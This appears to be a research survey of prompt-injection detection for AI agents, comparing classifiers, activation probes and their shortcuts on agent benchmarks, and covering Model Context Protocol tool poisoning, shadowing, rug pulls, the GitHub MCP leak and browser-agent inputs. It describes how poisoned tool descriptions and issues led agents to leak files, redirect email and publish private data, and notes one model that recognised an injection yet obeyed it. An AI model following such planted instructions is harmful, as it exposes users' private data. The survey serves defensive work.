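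Adding the user's request to a small classifier's input helped less. One of the fifteen detectors, Sheltron, has an input slot for the user's goal. Filling it raised Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, the share of benign outputs it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the slot, so its training may not have prepared it for this input.

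On BIPIA, the judges caught just 14.9% and 8.3% of injections. Every method except PIGuard missed most of the task-irrelevant injections, which ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard was next with 39%, and every other detector or judge caught 20% or less. Biswas had found a similar weakness in three classifiers.

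Liu suggests that the judges' prompt may be part of the cause, since it asks about actions and instructs the model to ignore ordinary requests between people. But the prompt also mentions "tasks the user did not ask for", which on a plain reading covers an unrelated task. Liu did not test any other wording.

These misses matter more when an agent can do real damage, such as by transferring money, than when it wastes the user's time with an irrelevant poem. All of AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make the agent take an action. The weakness would be more serious if detectors also missed harmful instructions that sound routine. At least one detector can recognise some of these, since Horizon-Labs caught all of the InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench, many of which read like everyday requests.

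### Does the form of the training inputs decide the result?

Liu's explanation fits the other detectors less well than it fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. Prompt Guard 2 has no documented training on agent inputs, yet it caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the detector's training data only as a large corpus of known attacks. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports that the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on Meta's own test, far above any of Liu's three figures. The card also reports a test on AgentDojo that Liu's table does not record, so Meta's developers may have had that benchmark in mind when they chose among versions.

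Sheltron's developers did train it on agent inputs. It caught 95.2% of the attacks in τ-bench but only 20.1% of those in AgentDojo, so training a detector on agent inputs does not guarantee that it will catch most attacks on agents.

Prismor, which was trained on ordinary prompt injections, did well on AgentDojo and badly on the other two benchmarks. Liu's explanation is that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, as direct injections usually do, while the attacks in the other two are less explicit. This is plausible, but it concerns the wording of the attacks, whereas the explanation for PIGuard concerned the material around them. Both probably matter, and the term "form" loosely covers both.

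PIGuard was probably trained on some structured attacks. Li and Liu found that public datasets contained few attacks in formats such as CSV, so they generated 435 more in 17 formats, including JSON, tables, emails and webpages. These made up well under 1% of the training set, and they describe all of them as injections. If the training data held few harmless records in the same formats, the classifier could have learned to treat the format itself as a sign of an attack, much as Fomin's probes could exploit datasets with only one class. In Li and Liu's experiments, adding the samples raised accuracy on attacks from 70.2% to 76.0% but lowered it on harmless sentences with trigger words from 75.2% to 64.3%. They didn't test harmless records in these formats, so it's still a guess that the classifier learned to flag the format.

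Liu also changed the format of the inputs without changing the detectors. Removing the YAML keys, so that PIGuard received only the values, cut its false positive rate on AgentDojo from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the attacks caught at the default threshold. The format therefore causes many of the false alarms. At 1% FPR, however, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks. This doesn't fully test the explanation, because a bank record without its keys is still not an email, but it does show that an operator can't fix the detector just by removing the keys.

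The strong and weak detectors also differ in age and design. Horizon-Labs reads up to 2,048 tokens, while PIGuard reads 512 and would miss anything later in a long output. This limit can't explain most of PIGuard's failure on AgentDojo, since Prismor has the same limit and caught 72.2%, but it may affect smaller differences. Isolating the effect of form would require training one architecture twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs, and testing both versions on new tools. The current evidence for this explanation is two training sets and a set of correlations.

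The detection rates are probably higher than a deployed detector would achieve. Liu chose each threshold on the same benign inputs used to test it, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The attacks were also fixed texts from public benchmarks, not adaptive attacks. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot's injection classifier failed to flag the email used in the EchoLeak attack. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) links this failure to a shortage of realistic training data.

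Liu, the preprint's only author, states that the AI assistant Claude wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under Liu's direction. Liu has published the code, so others can check the results. The false-positive rates are the safest results to rely on, because they don't depend on what an attacker does. But real tool outputs are messier than the synthetic records in AgentDojo and τ-bench, so a developer would have to repeat the clean replay with the company's own tools to learn how often a detector will stop the agent's work over a harmless message like "Password updated."

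## Probes inside an agent, tested in applications they have not seen

PIGuard misclassified "Password updated." with only that string as input. A probe inside the agent has more information, because just before the model replies, its activations reflect the request, the earlier tool calls and the latest tool output. They may therefore contain evidence about whether an instruction belongs to the task.

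A probe might also work better on new formats, because the agent's model has already converted the YAML, JSON or HTML into activations. An injected instruction has to change those activations before it can change the agent's next action. A probe that detects this change might therefore work on the output of an unfamiliar tool, and perhaps on a screenshot. But Fomin's probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

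### High scores on unseen tasks and attacks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on activations from eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, running as agents on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Each time the agent was about to act, they recorded its activations just before the reply and labelled them positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

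In their hardest test, Dong and colleagues used applications, attack templates and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly too high, because they chose each model's best layer on the same test data. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on English runs also worked on a Chinese copy of the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.940.

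When Qwen3-8B processed other agents' transcripts, its probe did about as well as each agent's own probe. An operator of a closed model could therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector, although the detector would use the small model's internal state, not the agent's.

All the negatives came from runs that contained an attack, either before the injection arrived or later, when the agent had just read something else. The positives therefore differed from the negatives in when they occurred and how much text the agent had read, as well as in whether the agent had just read the injection.

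### Seven numbers that ignore the model

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how well a detector could do using those differences alone. They repeated the procedure on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, collecting about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each. They fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers computable without the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, of the latest tool output and of all tool outputs together.

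This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, and the four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. AgentDojo puts its attacks in fixed places, so agents meet them at predictable moments, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

Testing on new applications doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works there too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already warned about shortcuts in their paper *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. Dong and colleagues replied by showing that the gap between training and held-out AUROC narrows as the training set grows, which they took as a sign that the probe relies less on shortcuts. But a shortcut that works equally well in both sets leaves no gap, which weakens their reply.

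### Five versions of one moment

To remove these cues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with altered versions of the same moment in the same task. In one banking task, the agent has just opened a bill the user wants to pay.

- In the **real attack**, the bill contains the attacker's request inside a formatted block that poses as a message from the user.
- The **plain-text attack** contains the same request without the block.
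- The **clean twin** is the same moment in a run with no injection.
- The **harmless look-alike** keeps the block but replaces the request with a notice, such as news that a meeting has moved.
- The **harmless instruction** is a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good detector flags only the real attack and the plain-text attack. Against clean twins, the seven-number baseline fell to an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75, and length was the only one of its features that still helped. The standard probes reached a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones, so they had learned something about the injection. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they also flagged most clean twins and nearly all look-alikes.

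### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives. They also added the other moments from the clean runs as negatives and the plain-text attacks as positives. They kept harmless instructions out of training.

They tested the new probes in two settings. The "seen" setting used different user tasks from the same four AgentDojo applications. For the "new" setting, they trained the probes on two of the applications and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all six possible pairs. The figures are medians over the six models.

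| Measure | Standard probe, seen | Matched negatives, seen | Standard probe, new | Matched negatives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

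Part of the improvement comes from switching the classifier to regularised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small. Trained on the standard data, that classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications, so the added data accounts for most of the fall in these rates.

In new applications, the probes kept their low false-alarm rates but missed far more plain-text attacks. The probes score everything lower in an unfamiliar application, so more attacks fall below the 0.5 threshold. However, they got better at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks but cause more false alarms.

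### Which examples remove which shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath also added each ingredient separately, with the classifier and layer held fixed.

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged, seen | Look-alikes flagged, seen | Clean twins flagged, new | Plain-text attacks flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 39% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 33% | 83% |
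| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 24% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 16% | 60% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 6% | 56% |

Adding clean twins, the same moments without an injection, to the training data mainly stops the probe from relying on position in the conversation, because a moment that appears both with and without an injection no longer predicts the label. Extra clean data from elsewhere in the conversation helps much less, so a developer needs clean runs of the same tasks rather than just more ordinary traffic.

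Look-alikes stop the probe from relying on formatting, because the same block now appears in the training data with both labels. They also account for most of the drop in detection of plain-text attacks in new applications, where adding look-alikes alone cut detection from 87% to 60%. Adding plain-text attacks as positive examples did not reverse the drop, and detection with the full training set was 58%.

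What the new probes learned about formatting carried over only partly to other attack templates. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind two shorter prefixes that appeared only in attacks in the training data. The probes flagged 49% of these notices in seen applications and 21% in new ones, compared with about a tenth of the look-alikes in the familiar block. Training on look-alikes in every template might help, but Kale and Vishwanath have not tested this.

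### Detection in new applications depends on the threshold

An operator can use a probe as a fast first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower check, such as a judge. A false alarm then leads to an extra check instead of stopping the task. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many checks each probe would require if 1% of tool outputs carried attacks, and what share of the successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) it would flag. The results for new applications depend heavily on how the operator sets the threshold.

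| Threshold | Successful attacks flagged, standard probe | Successful attacks flagged, matched negatives | Checks per million outputs, standard probe | Checks per million outputs, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 290,000 | 41,000 |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 80% | 82% | 60,000 | 37,000 |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the new application | 87% | 74% | 23,000 | 21,000 |

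When its threshold is set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe catches more attacks with similar overhead. The stricter threshold lies above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides much of the shortcut without new training. The operator needs to collect normal outputs from the new application but no examples of attacks. This option is less attractive if many normal outputs contain harmless instructions. If a tenth did, Kale and Vishwanath project 37,000 checks for the standard probe and 26,000 for theirs.

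Results also varied widely between models, which the medians do not show. With each threshold set so that 5% of clean twins raised false alarms, matched negatives increased detection in new applications from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B. Detection rose only from 23% to 31% on Qwen3.5-9B and fell slightly on both of Nvidia's Nemotron models. With the threshold carried over from the training applications, the new probe caught clearly more successful attacks than the standard one on two models and clearly fewer on two others. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

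For new text applications, the evidence supports fewer false alarms at the default threshold but no general gain in detection. The applications were new only in their tools, data and tasks. They all came from AgentDojo, and the formatted attacks used a template from the training data. The drop in plain-text detection is a concern for real deployments because attackers there have no reason to use a familiar template.

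### The same data in a text filter

The training data doesn't depend on activations, so Kale and Vishwanath also used it to train a simple text filter. Its inputs are the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, with more weight on those that appear in few outputs. It can't use position in the conversation, but it can learn formatting. In applications it had seen, the new data cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%, and the share of clean twins from 51% to 8%.

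In new applications, this filter ranked formatted attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the probe. But its threshold transferred badly. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the filter caught 38% of successful attacks, against 82% for the probe. With a threshold set on the new application's traffic, it caught 87%, against 74% for the probe. When the text filter was trained on the standard data and its threshold was set in this second way, it caught 99%.

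A probe is therefore not necessarily better at finding attacks in unfamiliar tool outputs. The text filter probably benefits from the fixed wording of AgentDojo's template, since it does worse without it. On plain-text attacks in new applications, the filter's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the probe, and at the default threshold the filter caught none of them. The comparison also leaves out stronger text detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, so it isn't enough to decide which approach an operator should choose.

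### Recognising an attack and being influenced by it

A model's activations can show that it has encountered an injection without showing that it will follow it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs for each model. It scored the attacks the model followed separately from those it did not.

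On Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794, but they did well on different attacks. PIShield, a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, reached 0.898 on unsuccessful attacks but only 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, reached 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on unsuccessful ones. The pattern was the same on Gemma-4-26B, where Attention Tracker again had the highest AUROC on successful attacks, at 0.887.

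Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model easily recognises an obvious injection and so refuses it, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but influences the reply more. Successful and unsuccessful attacks may also differ in wording or length, which could explain the results instead. Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks by adding a directive, and these make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large on Qwen, so the directive is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They also adapted all five methods to a single prompt format, which may have favoured some of them.

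Their version of the probe from Dong and colleagues also did better on successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.855. This fits Kale and Vishwanath's finding that, on four of their six models, the agent had obeyed far fewer of the attacks their probe missed than of those it caught. The overall detection rate may therefore understate such a probe's value to an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm.

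Whenever their probe's score passed 0.5, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, so that the agent would act on information already in its activations. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% and raised the share of clean tasks completed from 65.6% to 69.1%. Inserting the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 54.3% of clean tasks.

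### Scrambled banners and untested images

The agents above read only text. Li and colleagues studied one that also reads screenshots, the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 80 recorded web tasks. They placed an injection in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's accessibility tree or in a tool output, and trained a separate probe for each location. On 20 held-out tasks, the probes' AUROCs were 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for the accessibility tree and 0.771 for tool outputs.

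For both kinds of text, four numbers computed without the model's activations gave a score of 1.000. One of the four was the difference in prompt length from a clean copy of the same step, which is zero for every clean input and positive for every injected one. The perfect score follows from how Li and colleagues built the pairs, and an operator would have no clean copy to compare with. On screenshots, where a banner adds essentially no tokens, the same four numbers gave only 0.614, so length can't explain the probe's 0.998.

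To find out what the probe had detected, they redrew each banner in the same place, colour and font with different contents. The probe ranked attacks above blank banners with an AUROC of 0.990. The AUROC fell to 0.718 against harmless messages, and to 0.489, about chance, against the attack's own text with its letters scrambled. The probe seems to have responded largely to the presence of a banner full of lettering. It may also have picked up some meaning, since it scored the attack above the harmless message in 18 of 20 pairs, but those pairs included only five different harmless messages.

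Li and colleagues also trained a probe on the two kinds of text injection and tested it on the banners. Its AUROC was 0.512 (95% interval 0.399 to 0.618). This is the most direct test of transfer from text to images among these studies, but it is a weak one because the text probes had learned little about injections. When Li and colleagues compared text attacks with harmless insertions of similar length, the probes tended to score the harmless text higher. The result therefore doesn't show that a good text probe would fail on screenshots.

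Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) obtained better results on images in *SALLIE*, but they trained their detector on text and images together. The detector compares an input's activations with stored examples and scores the input by how many of its nearest neighbours are malicious. Built on the small model Phi-3.5-vision, it caught all 646 visual attacks but also flagged 11% of benign images.

The results varied sharply between models. The version built on Gemma-3 caught 99% of attacks from one visual benchmark but missed all 140 from another, which consisted of text prompts that Azov and colleagues had rendered as images. The Phi version missed none of the 140. When they averaged Gemma's activations over all input positions instead of reading only the last token, the Gemma version missed only 24% of them, so the activations carried some trace of the attacks.

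The benign images came from collections of questions about pictures and charts, not from harmless text rendered the same way as the attacks. The detector could therefore have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the rendering, much as the web agent's probe responded to scrambled banners.

A fairer test of transfer would be to train a probe on text injections, along with matched clean texts and look-alikes, and then test it on screenshots, with blank, scrambled and harmless banners as controls. None of these studies did both. Kale and Vishwanath could run much of this test with models they already used, since Qwen3.5-9B comes from a family built to accept images as well as text.

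## Tool descriptions and servers under the Model Context Protocol

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reads the descriptions of its tools before running any of them, so a filter on tool outputs runs too late to check those descriptions. Kale and Vishwanath's probes run after the model has read the descriptions, but every injection in their training data was in a tool output.

### What a server sends and when the model uses it

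Suppose a user adds a server that converts currencies. The server sends each tool's name, description and parameter schema, in which each parameter can have its own description, such as "three-letter currency code". An agent framework, the library that connects the tools to the model, then puts this text into the model's context. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) audited the code of twelve frameworks and found none with a deliberate defence against malicious descriptions.

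The user then asks what a hotel in Tokyo costs in euros. The model reads the tool descriptions to choose a tool and the parameter descriptions to fill in the arguments. The server returns the converted amount or an error message. The specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the call. An attacker can therefore also put injected text in error messages.

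| Text from the server | What the model uses it for | Filter on user prompts | Filter on tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and description | Choosing a tool | Never receives it | Never receives it |
| Parameter descriptions | Writing the arguments | Never receives them | Never receives them |
| Result | Deciding the next step | Never receives it | Receives it |
| Error message | Correcting a failed call | Never receives it | Receives it if the developer routes errors through the filter |

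Neither filter therefore checks tool descriptions for attacks, so the developer has to add a third check when the client loads the list. That check should include the parameter descriptions, since *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks placed there. The paper also describes instructions written in invisible characters. A person reviewing the description on a screen can't see them, but a text filter receives them with the rest of the string.

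### Instructions by design

Passing tool descriptions through a filter is easier than deciding what the filter should look for. Many text detectors learn to find instructions to a model in places where only data belongs, but tool descriptions are supposed to contain such instructions. For example, the specification advises developers to state in a description how long a shopping basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

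Suppose the currency tool's description instructs the agent to call the tool whenever the user wants a price in another currency, and to ask for a date if the user wants a past rate. These instructions are harmless and useful. If the description also includes a rule for handling the user's email, that rule is an attack, because a currency server has no authority over email. The rule can have the same grammar and tone as the harmless instructions and contain no alarming words.

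A classifier trained to flag tool descriptions that give instructions about other tools could also flag honest ones. A login tool's description may legitimately say that it must run before every other tool on its server. A company may install a security server whose description tells the agent to consult it before changing any file, but the same instruction from an unknown server would be an attempt to take over the agent. Whether the instruction is legitimate depends on what the user or operator installed the server to do, which isn't in the description. A judge might be able to use this information if the client supplied it along with the full list of tools.

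### The first public accounts of tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing malicious instructions in a tool's description. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Invariant Labs, a seller of security software for agents, published on 1 April 2025.

Researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The user saw a simple calculator, but the model also received an instruction to pass along the contents of private files, and it did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call in a dialog that did not show the full arguments.

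A filter on tool outputs could not have prevented this, because the files had left the user's computer before the server returned anything. A scan of the tool's description would have examined the instruction, and a filter on tool calls would have examined the files, which were passed in an argument that addition doesn't need.

In a second demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious server's description contained a rule about the other server's email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It works because the model reads all the descriptions in one context, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tools. Willison connected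 the problem to the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate powers.

Shadowing defeats a filter that inspects only the server in use. The email server's descriptions and outputs were clean, and the malicious server did not need to run a tool. A scan of every connected server's descriptions would have included the rule, and a check on the tool call could have compared the recipient with the user's request. Even a scan of every description can fail if it checks each one separately. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites an attack called ShareLock that is spread over several descriptions, so a filter may have to read them all together, as the model does.

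### Descriptions that change after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. The server can replace a description later, and if the client doesn't compare the new version with the old one, the approval carries over to text that nobody has checked. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* points out that the protocol has no way to pin a description to a version.

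Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of a tool's description that changes if any character does. The client computes the hash at approval and again whenever it fetches the tool list. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), published ten days after the first warning, announced a scanner for both poisoned descriptions and rug pulls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and servers, also calls for comparing tool schemas with a stored baseline and grading changes by severity.

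This kind of comparison only has to detect that the text has changed, so it doesn't depend on recognising malicious instructions. But legitimate updates also trigger it, and someone then has to decide whether the new wording is acceptable, which is the same hard question as before. It also doesn't help against a server that was malicious from the start, or one that changes its code but keeps its descriptions the same.

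Under the July 2026 revision of the specification, a server's tool list must not differ between connections, though it may differ with the caller's permissions. An honest server therefore shows an auditor the same descriptions as a user with the same permissions, but a malicious server can ignore the rule. Servers also now state how long a client may reuse its copy of the list. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid needless fetching. It is not a security measure, because when the time runs out (five minutes in the specification's example), the client fetches whatever the server then offers.

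### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that an agent can leak private data even when every tool description is accurate. A user's agent, Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4, could access one public repository and several private ones through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can open an issue (a public bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers opened one that contained instructions for the agent.

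The user asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad. The researchers used demonstration repositories, although the case is often called an incident. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the proof of concept did not rely on a bug in GitHub's server.

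A scan of the tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong here, and a hash would have matched. The instruction arrived in a tool output, so an output filter would have received it but might not have recognised it. People write issues to ask for work on a repository, so requests are as normal there as in tool descriptions. Invariant Labs claims that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack, but it gives no figures and had a competing product to sell.

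The last chance to stop the leak was the tool call that published the data. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". A filter on tool calls would have received the private details before they were published, but it would have needed information about which repositories were private. Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule that can be enforced without judging the text.

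### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. It has 1,348 test cases, built using 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. Each case pairs a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, whose description the model receives alongside the server's own tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the malicious action, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

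Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type, at 46.7%, kept the tool call the user wanted but changed one of its arguments. This is harder for a filter on tool calls to catch, because the agent calls the expected tool at the expected moment.

In two side experiments, Wang and colleagues added stock injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, to the poisoned descriptions. The additions raised average attack success by only 2.0 and 2.6 points. Attackers can therefore leave out the phrases that a simple text classifier is most likely to detect, with little loss of success.

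Wang and colleagues also moved attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They suggest that an instruction in a tool output is prominent because the model has just read it, while the same instruction in a description is one entry in a long list and doesn't specify when to act. They tested this on only one model, with and without reasoning. If the result holds more widely, a detector trained on tool-output attacks learns from texts that would mostly fail as tool descriptions, and the attacks that succeed in descriptions may look quite different.

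MCPTox records the tool call a model proposes but doesn't execute it. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools, testing 45 attack scenarios across 18 models and 12 frameworks (one of them OpenAI's bare interface, as a baseline), and set up a server to record any stolen secrets that reached it. The attack succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9%, but these successes varied widely in severity. In 64.9% of them, the strongest evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, about 256 runs, the planted secret arrived there.

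The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine frameworks. Two others had lower rates, though not by design. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, and AG2 (4.6%) restricts what it can execute. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all five.

The attack success rate varied widely by model, from 49.7% on Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.4% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the attack in 8 of 530 runs and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, every model refused less than 3% of the time, and more capable models were often more vulnerable. That pattern no longer holds for the best recent models, at least against fixed attack texts. Shaikh and Montaruli did not adapt their attacks to each model's behaviour, but a determined attacker would.

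When acting as the agent, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes called the attack a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. This is a reason to try such a model as a separate judge whose answer could stop the tool call.

### Detectors tested on tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli report the most complete result, which covers both attacks and benign descriptions. They tested a very simple detector, a set of regular expressions (fixed text patterns) based on the commonly recommended checks. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios (a TPR of 44.4%) and 9 of 125 benign descriptions (an FPR of 7.2%). Only 26 of the scenarios put the attack in the main description, while others used places such as tool responses, so some of the 25 misses were probably attacks in text the detector did not check.

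The servers in MCPTox have about eight tools each. At an FPR of 7.2% per description, about 45% of harmless servers of that size would have at least one flagged tool if errors were independent. A false alarm on a description does less harm than one on a tool output, because the client can check descriptions when the user adds the server, and a person can then review a flagged one before any work depends on it. But if nearly half of installations produce a warning, users will soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

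Few results exist for general injection detectors on tool descriptions. In the clearest one, *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) tested PromptLocate, a recent general detector, which flagged every benign description. The paper doesn't explain why, but a detector that looks for instructions to a model would be expected to flag tool descriptions, since they contain such instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that several detectors also flag many ordinary tool outputs, but an FPR of 100% makes a detector useless at that threshold, whatever its TPR. No published test seems to report both rates for Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard on ordinary poisoned descriptions, so how far training on chat text carries over to tool descriptions is still largely unknown.

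Training on MCP data appears to help. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) trained several classifiers on tool descriptions and reports that two did well: the language model BERT and a support vector classifier, an older and simpler method. No single feature marked a description as malicious, so the classifiers had to rely on the overall context, which fits the argument about authority. But Fomin's results on held-out datasets are a reason not to trust such scores until someone tests the classifiers on descriptions from servers and attackers absent from the training data.

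Commercial and open-source scanners often combine keyword rules with a judge, which can wrongly flag powerful tools, such as those that delete files. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes the false positives of Cisco's scanner to a judge that reads descriptions instead of code and labels tools unsafe because of what they can legitimately do.

False alarms also make it hard to tell how common tool poisoning is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan of 83 randomly chosen servers that reported poisoning in 5.5% of them. A scanner with a false-positive rate like that of Shaikh and Montaruli's patterns could produce that figure from harmless servers alone. In *MalTool* (2026), a study mainly of malicious tool code, two researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged. They found no explicit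 malicious behaviour in any.

Attackers do even better when they optimise their descriptions. *Spoofing the Toolbox* tested four detectors made for MCP. The detectors with keyword rules caught every example of at least one attack, but the best of the four flagged only 6.36% of the descriptions from another attack. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write names and descriptions that lead an agent to choose a tool and give it private information. These descriptions contain no overt instruction and present the information as something the tool needs. Jia and colleagues found existing detectors insufficient against them.

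In that case, the text filter may find little to flag even if it receives everything, because a legitimate tool may need some of the same information. A check on the arguments has more evidence because it receives the private data that the agent is about to send, but it must still determine whether the tool needs that data.

### What the specification asks of clients

The most relevant binding rule in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, forbids trusting annotations from untrusted servers. These annotations include yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). A hostile server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

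The Model Context Protocol sets no comparable rule for descriptions, which have far more influence on the model. It does not require clients to scan descriptions, store a copy or ask for approval again after a change. It does require some checks of tool definitions. Clients that connect over HTTP, for example, must reject a tool whose definition contains an invalid setting for web headers. Those checks concern format, which a program can verify exactly.

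Most of the security guidance is advisory. Clients should show users which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, display a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before the model reads them and keep a log. A person should always be able to refuse a call. Displaying the full inputs would have shown an attentive user the leak in the Cursor demonstration, but it would have helped less in the GitHub case if the user had already chosen to allow every call. The specification also suggests adding a server identifier to tool names when two servers offer tools with the same name. This prevents mix-ups between tools but does not prevent shadowing, because the model still reads every description.

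According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap updated on 16 November 2026, the next version is due on 30 March 2027. The security work it lists concerns the identity and permissions of agents, not the content of tool descriptions. However, a planned change called "progressive discovery" would affect filters, because a client would load tool descriptions as it needed them instead of loading the full list at the start. The model would then receive new descriptions in the middle of a task, possibly after it had read private data, and a scan at installation would no longer be enough, even for a server whose descriptions never changed.

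## The same webpages read as HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot

A tool description reaches the model as text, but a browser agent may read a webpage as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. A detector that works on one format may fail on another. Tests often can't isolate the effect of the format, because the attacks or the websites change along with it.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept both constant. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of webpages, with every page in all four views. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one carries an injection. The researchers, from the AI search company Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, took 32,187 of the injections from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 are synthetic and come from *BrowseSafe*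 (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which generated them for an earlier benchmark of HTML pages.

### Building the pairs

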